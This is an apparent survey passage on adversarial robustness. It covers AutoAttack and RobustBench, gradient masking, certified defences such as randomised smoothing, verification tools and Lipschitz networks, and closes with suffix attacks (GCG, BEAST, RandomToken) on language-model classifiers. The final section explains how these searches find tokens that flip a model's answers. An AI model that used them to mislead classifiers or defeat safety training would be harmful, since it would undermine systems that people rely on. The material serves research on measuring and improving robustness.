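where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The value turns positive when the network makes a mistake. For logits of 5, 2 and 1, with the first class correct, it is −3/4. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −3/4. Carlini and Wagner's logit penalty, by contrast, grows with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could still disturb an attack based on it.

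The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. With the usual loss, robust accuracy averaged over 43 networks was 54.84% under the best ordinary PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. With the new loss, Auto-PGD reduced it to 48.53%.

The table shows why AutoAttack needs several attacks. It gives the robust accuracy under each attack alone for the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues released and for three defences from 2019 and 2020. One defence controls the distance to the decision boundary during training (level sets), another keeps only the strongest activations in each layer (k-winners-take-all), and the third penalises irregular gradients (Jacobian regularisation).

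| Network | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Level sets | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |

On the ordinary adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other. On each of the other networks, at least one attack fails badly, though not always the same one. Testing the level-set network with only the usual loss would have made it look almost twice as robust as it is. The figures in the last column are lower than those for the best single attack because different attacks succeed on different images.

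AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49 deterministic networks in the study. For the other network, its figure was 0.03 points higher, but the designers had used 180 restarts of 200 steps on each image. In the few cases where a proof sets a lower limit on robust accuracy, AutoAttack comes close to it. The designers of one MNIST network proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack gave 93.96%. For a five-layer CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, the proven limit is 32.24% and the AutoAttack figure is 32.64%. Both networks were trained to make such proofs possible, so the gap may be wider for other networks.

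### Which defences the leaderboard admits

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, and a fixed attack is easy to disable by accident. RobustBench therefore turns away defences on which it would probably fail. Croce and colleagues set three conditions:

- **The network must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input.** Defences that round pixel values break this rule. An attacker then has to use weaker gradient-free searches or fit a smooth approximation by hand, which is hard to standardise.
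- **The same image must always produce the same output.** With a random defence, the robust accuracy itself varies from run to run, and noise in the gradients weakens the attack. Averaging over many draws does not always suffice.
- **The network must not run an optimisation for each image before it answers.** Some defences search for a cleaned-up version of the input first. Backpropagating through that search is very expensive or does not work at all.

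Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may bias the leaderboard, but they accept covering a limited class of defences in exchange for reliable scores. The ban on randomness excludes randomised smoothing, which adds noise so that its robustness can be proved. A defence's absence from the leaderboard is therefore no evidence against it.

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a network that meets all three conditions, as it did with the k-winners-take-all network. The table shows a warning sign for that network, because Square Attack, which uses only outputs, did better than the three attacks that can use gradients. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The software now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. The leaderboard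 also accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders, and a separate column shows the lowest robust accuracy anyone has obtained.

### The standings and the disputed record

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the 98 CIFAR-10 networks ranked at a budget of 8/255. Their mean accuracy is 53.44% under attack and 87.49% on unaltered images (clean accuracy). The robust average covers networks from 2018 onwards, including a few defences whose accuracy AutoAttack reduced to almost zero, so it is a better summary of the literature than of what is now possible.

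Bunzel gives the record as 75.28% robust accuracy with 93.6% clean accuracy. It belongs to MeanSparse, an operator that can be added to a trained network to suppress small variations of its internal features around their average. By April 2026, RobustBench listed a lower figure for this entry, 73.10%, in its column of best known results. That figure came from an Auto-PGD attack that replaced the operator with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, a technique from the 2018 study of masked gradients.

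The same thing happened to the other MeanSparse entries. The third row comes from RobustBench's ranking for CIFAR-100, a task with 100 classes of small images.

| Network to which MeanSparse was added | Without it, best known | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
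| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

When the attack accounts for the operator, all three networks score slightly worse with it than without it. The apparent gain was due to gradient masking, which the automatic warning did not catch. A different add-on places a layer based on differential equations on top of a robust network, and it had raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 71.28%. Adversarial examples transferred from the underlying network lowered that to 64.20%, below the 66.56% that the underlying network scores alone.

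The leading result on RobustBench is 73.71%, from the WideResNet-94-16 without MeanSparse, a network from 2024. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained on the same principle, scores 44.04%. The top score was 65.87% in late 2020 and rose to 71.07% with a network from 2023. Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard from after 2024.

Newer attacks have hardly changed the scores of plain adversarially trained networks. MALT, an attack from 2024, lowered the robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-100 network from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000. This supports the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues that PGD comes close to the true maximum of the loss for networks trained with their method. The large corrections to reported scores have been for defences that added something to this training.

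### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

A robust network usually makes more mistakes on ordinary images than an ordinarily trained one. Papers on defences seldom show how many more, because they compare a new robust network with earlier robust networks. Bunzel looked up the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained networks and calculated the difference for the four attack rankings. The last column uses only robust networks whose exact architecture had a published figure for ordinary training, which was 41 of the 98 in the first row.

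| Ranking | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.5 points |

The mean accuracy loss in the first row is 12.0 points when measured against the best ordinary classifier of any design, which reaches 99.5% on CIFAR-10. For the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the loss against that classifier averages 5.9 points. Comparing networks with the same architecture comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but the best classifier is the more relevant baseline for a company deciding what to deploy, because that is what the company gives up by choosing a robust network.

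The leading network has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, 5.8 points below the best ordinary classifier. The ordinarily trained WideResNet that RobustBench lists for comparison has 94.78% clean accuracy, only 1.1 points above the leading network, and 0% robust accuracy. This smaller gap understates how much clean accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because the leading network learned from hundreds of millions of extra images.

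Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the system is attacked. Suppose an ordinary classifier labels 99.5% of unaltered images correctly but no attacked ones, and all errors are equally bad. The robust network then makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 7% of the images are attacked (5.8 / (5.8 + 73.7)). Compared with the 94.78% network, the threshold is about 1.5%. The share of attacked images is probably far below both thresholds in most image services, so a robust network is mainly worthwhile where one successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

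### How far larger networks and more data can go

The jump from 44% to 74% came with larger networks and far more training images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues measured how much each contributes. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven versions of image generators, ranging from crude to very good. The researchers measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images that would be zero for a perfect generator. The best generator had an FID of 1.65.

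From these runs they fitted a formula for the loss L that a network with N parameters reaches after training on D images. For a perfect generator it is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. The third stays however much anyone spends. A separate fit converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, as 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. (This attack is cheaper than AutoAttack and gives figures about one point higher.)

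The exponents are small, so the loss falls slowly as networks and datasets grow. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Going from the smallest network to the largest on the same data, a 53-fold increase in size, lowers the loss by about 0.10, which corresponds to about seven points of accuracy.

Other things equal, a larger network is more robust, but a network can easily be too large for its data. Before the work of Bartoldson and colleagues, the best plain WideResNet had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. With the same training computation, they trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.59%. According to their formula, a network of half the ideal size can also reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation. Most of a network's robustness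 comes from the amount of adversarial training it has had, and its size matters mainly because it limits how much further training can add.

Their best network, the leaderboard entry with 73.71%, has 366 million parameters, more than any network in the fitted range. It trained on 500 million image presentations drawn from 300 million distinct artificial images, with some real ones mixed in. Training took a little over 10²¹ FLOPs.

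Setting the first two terms to zero leaves a constant loss of 0.48, which converts to an accuracy of 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues predict this plateau assuming perfect artificial images. For one of the better generators, with an FID of 1.76, the constant is 0.56 and the plateau is about 84%. A second formula, which treats data quality differently, fitted the same experiments about as well but gave a constant of 0.52, or a plateau of 87%. All of these values are extrapolated far beyond any network yet trained, and they apply only to WideResNets trained by one method.

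Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of the attacked images correctly, and calculate that a network would need about 10³⁰ FLOPs of training to match them. That is some 700 million times what their best network used, and would take 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024 about 3,000 years. Small changes in the fitted constants would move the figure by orders of magnitude, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. It is still a strong reason to think that scaling this recipe will not close the gap, and that any large advance has to come from better training methods or architectures.

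### Why each training step costs nine times as much

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because the trainer has to attack every image before the network can learn from it. The unit of compute here is one forward pass of one image. An ordinary training step takes about three units per image. The forward pass takes one, and the backward pass takes about two because it computes gradients for both the weights and the signals passing between layers.

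Bartoldson and colleagues use ten PGD steps for each image. They also use a loss called TRADES, which penalises both mistakes on the original image and differences between the network's outputs on the original and the attacked image. The bill for one image is as follows:

| Operation | Forward-pass equivalents |
|---|---|
| Output on the original image, which the attack needs for comparison | 1 |
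| Ten attack steps, each with one forward pass and one backward pass | 20 |
| Forward passes on the original and the attacked image for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

An attack step takes two units of compute instead of three because the attacker changes only the image and can skip the gradients for the weights. The total of 27 units is nine times the ordinary three. A more efficient program could save one unit by reusing the output on the original image, but the ten attack steps would still make up most of the total. Doubling the steps to twenty would raise the total to 47 units, almost 16 times the ordinary amount.

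### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

The test assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. If the assumption is wrong, the benchmark can count a sensible answer as an error. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the assumption on the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 labelled every attacked image and marked their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

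On average, the people were right on about 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 was right on 44%. If the people would also have been right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The claim that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label is based on this estimate.

Bartoldson and colleagues also counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This stricter count gives a lower number, 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. For example, if the attack has made a cat look like a bird, a network that answers "bird" is arguably right. The other invalid images had become too unclear to show anything in particular.

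This problem grows as networks become more robust. Faint patterns that mean nothing to a person can fool a weak network, but to fool a robust one, the attacker has to change the shapes and textures that people also rely on. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo reported in 2023 that attacks on robust networks also misled people more easily in larger photographs. The ten-step attacks used in training can also spoil images, so the network may learn some wrong labels.

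The study tested only three people, all from the research group and with little training for the task. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, so they also missed more than a tenth of the unaltered pictures. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, and some are hard to recognise without any attack. By this estimate, about three of the ten points of human error are unrelated to the attack. But the figure for human error may also be too low, because it assumes that people would get all of the other 7,371 images right, which nobody tested.

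The predicted plateau and human accuracy are both near 90%, but this match is suggestive at most and weaker than it looks. The predicted plateau shifts by several percentage points depending on the formula, and the human figure comes from three people. That figure also does not measure how robust people are, because the attacker targeted the network rather than people.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. However, the raters saw only images that the network had got wrong, so removing some of them could only improve its score. An attack on another network would also make different images invalid, so each entry would need its own human check. Even if the true share of invalid images is half as large, a perfect score is out of reach, and some of the remaining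 errors are due to invalid images.

### What a rank supports

A wide gap on this leaderboard is good evidence that one network resists small pixel changes better than another. With 10,000 test images, a robust accuracy near 74% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Comparisons between two networks are somewhat more precise because networks tend to fail on the same images, but a lead of a few tenths of a point could still disappear on a new set of images. The leading network's 30-point lead over that of Mądry and colleagues is too large to disappear this way.

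RobustBench also ranks CIFAR-10 networks on common corruptions, such as noise and blur, which involve no attacker, and the order differs from the ranking for pixel attacks. A WideResNet-70-16 that had led the pixel-attack ranking in 2021 classifies 82.82% of the corrupted images correctly. Several much smaller networks, trained with corruptions in mind, do better, and one reaches 86.60%. But among networks trained against pixel attacks, Croce and colleagues found that higher robust accuracy goes with higher accuracy on corrupted images. Training against attacks therefore helps with other distortions, but a network's rank against pixel attacks does not show how it compares with one trained for those distortions directly. Croce and colleagues add that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use, where an attacker need not respect a pixel limit.

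The leaderboard also does not measure how much computation a successful attack needs. AutoAttack fixes the number of steps and counts the images that the model still classifies correctly, so a better score means that the same number of steps finds fewer adversarial examples. The score does not show how many more steps an attack would need to succeed on the remaining images, or whether it could succeed at all.

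The training figures of Bartoldson and colleagues can be used to estimate how much computation a larger network adds to an attack. One forward pass of their best network takes about 10¹¹ FLOPs. An image that survives all four attacks requires the equivalent of at least 8,800 such passes, or roughly 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, which is about two seconds of work for one of the processors in their estimate. The same attack on the 6-million-parameter network would take about one-sixtieth of the computation. AutoAttack allows the same number of steps against both networks, so the difference comes entirely from the computation in each pass. Testing the best network on all 10,000 images takes about half a percent of the computation used to train it.

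## Randomised smoothing: proving that no attack exists

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one whose answer provably stays the same under every change to the input up to a certain size. Unlike a failed attack, such a proof rules out every attack within that limit, including those not yet invented. Lecuyer and colleagues first used the method for such proofs, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then derived a much stronger guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

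### A vote among noisy copies

The method works with any classifier, which researchers call the base classifier:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every value in every copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the base classifier on each copy.
3. Return the class with the most votes.

The whole procedure is itself a classifier, called the smoothed classifier. An attacker who changes the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote cannot change much.

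Cohen and colleagues proved that no change shorter than the following radius alters the smoothed classifier's answer:

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability that the base classifier assigns the winning class to a noisy copy of the input, and p_B is the same probability for the runner-up class. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean. It is 0 for 50%, 2.33 for 99% and −2.33 for 1%. The radius is a Euclidean (L2) distance.

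Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the base classifier gives 99% of the noisy copies the same class. The runner-up then has at most 1%, and the radius is

0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

The proof uses the worst case among all base classifiers that would produce this 99%. With two classes, the worst-case classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, 2.33 standard deviations from the image. A change of length 1.0 is two standard deviations, which leaves the boundary 0.33 standard deviations away, and 63% of the noisy copies are still assigned to the original class. At 1.16, the centre of the cloud of copies reaches the boundary and the vote is tied. With any other base classifier that gives the same 99%, the original class still wins the vote after any change shorter than 1.16, so the guarantee requires no knowledge of the network's inner workings.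 Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

The noise in this example moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of about 28, far more than any change that the certificate covers. Networks trained on clean images often fail on such inputs, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images.

### Why the guarantee comes with a confidence level

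Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues classified 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh ones to estimate its probability, p_A. In the formula, they used a lower limit for p_A that had at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true value. They assigned all the remaining probability to the runner-up, and abstained if the lower limit was not above 50%.

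The 0.1% is the chance of an unlucky draw of noise, and a cleverer attacker cannot raise it. It applies to each image separately, so a test on 10,000 images could produce about ten false certificates on average.

The number of samples also caps the radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is about 99.993% and the radius is 3.8σ. If all of 1,000 copies agree, the radius is 2.5σ. A hundred times as much computation extends the largest possible radius by only about half.

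### Euclidean distance and the pixel budget

The radius of 1.16 does not cover the usual budget for CIFAR-10. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves the image by

8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74

The certificate does cover a budget of 5/255, which corresponds to a distance of 1.09. For the certificate to reach 1.74 at the same noise level, the base classifier would have to give the same answer on about 99.975% of the noisy copies.

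In other directions, the certificate covers larger changes than the pixel budget allows. A Euclidean distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel value by the whole brightness range, or 1,000 values by eight steps each. A Euclidean certificate also holds for a pixel budget if its radius reaches the budget's farthest corner. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), earlier researchers achieved leading certified results for pixel budgets this way.

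### What smoothing costs

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no change within the budget alters the answer. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet photographs, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at a radius of 0.5 |
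| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at a radius of 1.0, 19% at 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at a radius of 3.0 |

More noise extends the radius but hides more of the picture, so the classifier makes more mistakes on unaltered photographs.

Each certificate also takes a lot of computation. On one graphics processor of the time, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds and certifying an ImageNet photograph took 110. The 100,100 forward passes are about eleven times as many as AutoAttack uses on an image that it fails to break. A larger base network needs more computation for each pass but doesn't need more passes, so the computation for a certificate grows only in proportion to that for a single pass. For this reason, smoothing was the only certified defence that anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet photographs by 2019.

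Predicting a label without a certificate requires far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of the photographs. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit these abstentions by pushing an image towards a tied vote, which can happen just inside the certified radius. The system then usually gives no answer, which may be enough to cause harm in some uses.

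### Exact verification

Exact verification can prove that the network itself is robust, without adding noise. A verification tool takes a network, an image and a budget. Given enough time, it returns either an adversarial example or a proof that no change within the budget alters the network's answer.

Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. For a fixed set of active units, the network reduces to a linear formula, which the tool could easily check. But some units may be active for one input within the budget and inactive for another. Twenty such units allow about a million combinations, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*. This means that no known method avoids this kind of growth in the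 worst case.

In practice, tools avoid checking most of the combinations. A tool first computes limits on the network's outputs that hold for every perturbation within the budget. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case these limits allow, the proof is complete. Otherwise the tool splits the problem into two cases, one where an undecided unit is active and one where it is inactive, and computes tighter limits for each. It keeps splitting until it has settled every case or run out of time.

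The networks in the latest annual competition for such tools ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, performed on five of the tasks. Each question pairs one network with one set of permitted changes.

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Settled |
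|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 questions allowed only one pixel to change, while the transformer questions allowed every value to change by 1/255. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The designers of the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer tasks had left out images that a quick method could already prove robust, so an average image would be easier. Still, the leading network on RobustBench has 366 million parameters, more than any network in the competition.

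Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but a false proof would probably go unnoticed because the designers had also removed images with known adversarial examples. The organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other tasks.

For the hardest set of image classifiers, proofs took much more work than attacks. A deliberately simple tool ran PGD and then computed bounds without splitting any units. On 60 questions, it found 11 adversarial examples and no proofs. α,β-CROWN also found 11 adversarial examples, but it produced 27 proofs as well and left the other 22 questions open.

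### The bracket between proof and attack

An attack bounds a network's robust accuracy from above, and a proof bounds it from below:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

If the lower and upper bounds are close, the true value is known almost exactly, whatever attacks appear later. Ladner and colleagues give results for CIFAR-10 networks trained to make proofs about them feasible. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each image. Images on which it ran out of time may or may not have adversarial examples, so the upper bound counts them as well as the certified images.

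| Network | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Range for true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |

At 2/255, the wider network has a lower certified accuracy, but it may still be the more robust one. The tool ran out of time on more than twice as many of its images, so the bracket is too wide to tell. Across these four networks and two others, the tool left 2,994 images undecided and used about 35 days of computing time on them, at 1,000 seconds each.

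At a budget of 8/255, the certified networks that Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art reach a certified accuracy of 35.49%. The leading RobustBench network has an accuracy of 73.71% under attack, 38.2 points higher. These figures come from different networks, so they are not lower and upper bounds on the robustness of either one.

Better proofs for the certified network could narrow this gap only slightly, since its true robust accuracy is at most 36.83%. The gap exists mainly because training a network so that proofs are feasible lowers its accuracy. The certified network's clean accuracy is 57.19%, compared with 93.68% for the RobustBench leader. Cohen and colleagues had already noted that training for exact verification restricts what a network can learn. The leader may well be about as robust as it looks, but no one has proved that it is.

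### Proofs from a single pass

One answer to the expense of both methods is to build a network whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate, its Lipschitz constant L. For Euclidean distance, the certified radius is then

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the radius is about 0.35. Computing the certificate takes one forward pass and no sampling. A large lead does not certify any radius if the rate is unknown. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's lead of 10.2 vanished within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with a controlled rate had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

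Earlier Lipschitz networks mostly had no more than 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales a new design to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. It reports certified accuracy up to 8% higher than theirs at a radius of 1, with gains that continued as the networks grew. In this family, a larger model can be provably more robust, and the certificate still takes one forward pass.

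### What a certificate leaves uncovered

Proofs are most valuable where a designer's own attack is weak evidence of robustness. A correct certificate does not depend on the tester's skill, and no adaptive attack can overturn it. But it covers only the changes it specifies, which can be very narrow. In one competition task, tools had to determine whether a classifier's answer stayed the same when the camera moved. They settled up to 99 of the 100 questions, but the movements were only on the order of a hundred-thousandth of a metre or 0.00025 degrees.

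A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate guarantees the same mistake on every nearby image. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, but measuring it requires labels, which a system in use does not have.

A certifier's code can contain errors even when the theorem behind it is correct. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable faults in the code of one published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of MNIST images at a distance of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample.

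Language models are harder to certify than image classifiers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues have produced certificates for text that give the number of edits guaranteed not to change a model's answer. However, attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate the words of a text to each other, has no fixed limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. Researchers have built substitutes with such a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

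## Language-model classifiers from 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters: what size does to attack cost

Nobody can yet prove much about the robustness of large language models, so the evidence on whether size protects them comes from attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked text classifiers built from language models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. They attacked the classifiers before and after adversarial training and measured how much computation the attacker and defender each used.

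Earlier studies had found mixed effects of model size. According to Howe and colleagues, testers who tried to provoke harmful answers generally found larger models harder to mislead, but prompts that fill a long context with examples of bad behaviour often worked better on larger models. Most studies of attacks had kept the model sizes and defences fixed. A test with one attack budget can't show whether a larger model resists an attack or only delays it.

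### Models, tasks and the attacker's limits

Pythia is a family of ten language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers trained every model on the same public text, about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so comparing the models helps isolate the effect of size. Qwen2.5, from Alibaba, is a more capable family trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, much of it text written by larger models. Howe and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

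The researchers turned each language model into a classifier by replacing its output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with a small one that scores two classes. This shrinks the smallest Pythia model from 14 million to 7.6 million parameters. They then fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples of one task. The table gives the lowest accuracy they recorded on unaltered text for the smallest and largest Pythia models, and how many iterations of the main attack they ran when comparing model sizes.

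| Task | Question for the model | 7.6 million parameters | 11.6 billion parameters | Attack iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% | 10 |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% | 10 |
| PasswordMatch | Are these two passwords the same? | 99.5% | 99.5% | 10 |
| WordLength | Which of these two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% | 2 |
| Helpful | In which conversation is the assistant more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% | 2 |
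| Harmless | In which conversation is the assistant more harmless? | 59.4% | 68.8% | 2 |

In the main attack, the attacker may only add a ten-token suffix to the text. This limit corresponds to the perturbation budget in image tests. One suffix, added to an automated message about a failed download, includes the words "rheumatoid" and "pharmacological". In PasswordMatch and WordLength, the model has instructions to ignore anything after the last word, so no suffix can change the correct answer. For the other tasks, the researchers checked a random sample by hand. As is usual, they attacked only texts that the model had classified correctly.

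### Searching over words instead of pixels

PGD works on images because pixel values can be changed by small amounts. Tokens are discrete, so the attacker has to replace one with another, often of unrelated meaning. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which gives roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token suffixes. Even trying every replacement of just one token in a given suffix would take about 500,000 forward passes, because any of the ten positions could be changed.

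Greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the gradient to choose which token replacements to test. It starts from an arbitrary suffix. For every position in the suffix and every token in the vocabulary, a backward pass estimates how far putting that token there would push the model towards the wrong answer. The search samples from the most promising replacements, tests each sampled replacement with a forward pass, keeps the best one and repeats the process with the new suffix. It is greedy because it always takes the best single replacement it has found, even where changing two tokens together would work better.

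The forward passes are necessary because the gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. A replacement that looks good according to the gradient may have no effect, or even help the model classify the text correctly. Howe and colleagues tested 128 replacements in each iteration, so changing one token takes as much computation as about 130 forward passes. A PGD step takes as much as about two forward passes and changes all 3,072 values of a small image.

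Two of the attacks need no gradients. BEAST builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time, keeping the seven best partial suffixes at each step. RandomToken draws ten random tokens, checks whether they fool the model, and if not, draws again, up to 1,280 times in the comparison of model sizes.

All three attacks search only a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes. A failed attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness here than it is for images, where PGD seems to come close to the maximum loss on adversarially trained networks.

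### Larger models without adversarial training

Size alone had a mixed effect. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no apparent difference.

The Qwen2.5 results are just as uneven. Larger models resisted attacks somewhat better on film reviews and Harmless, no better on spam, and not clearly better on Helpful. The differences between sizes were smaller than in Pythia, partly because the range of sizes is narrower. Howe and colleagues suspect Qwen2.5's very large, partly synthetic training data is another reason. BEAST and RandomToken gave similar results to GCG, so the unevenness isn't specific to one search method.

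More recent work on other models also finds that the benefit of size depends on the attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and inserting a sentence into the text worked better the larger the model was. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 chat models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and reaches the same conclusion about size.

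This is plausibly because the classifiers learned their tasks from clean text, which contains few examples of nonsense at the end of an otherwise normal message. More parameters help a model fit its training examples but don't add examples of this kind.

Howe and colleagues did find a steady improvement with size on one additional task, in which Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests. They attribute it to the models' safety training, an explanation that fits their results on adversarial training. But the models also had to write an answer in this task, whereas in the others they chose between two classes. It's unclear from this comparison alone whether the safety training or the type of task explains the improvement.

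### Three senses of a higher attack cost

A larger model can raise the attack cost in three senses, and Howe and colleagues' results differ between them.

Computation per query always rises with model size. A forward pass takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, and a backward pass takes about 4. With the same number of steps, attacking the largest Pythia model takes about 1,500 times as much computation as attacking the smallest. This holds even for spam detection, where some larger models were easier to fool.

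**The number of steps** generally rises with size for Pythia but hardly changes for Qwen2.5. Howe and colleagues describe the Pythia pattern as consistent, but this seems to conflict with their own spam result, in which a larger model failed more often after the same ten iterations. The number of steps is the only one of the three measures that shows whether harmful suffixes have become harder to find.

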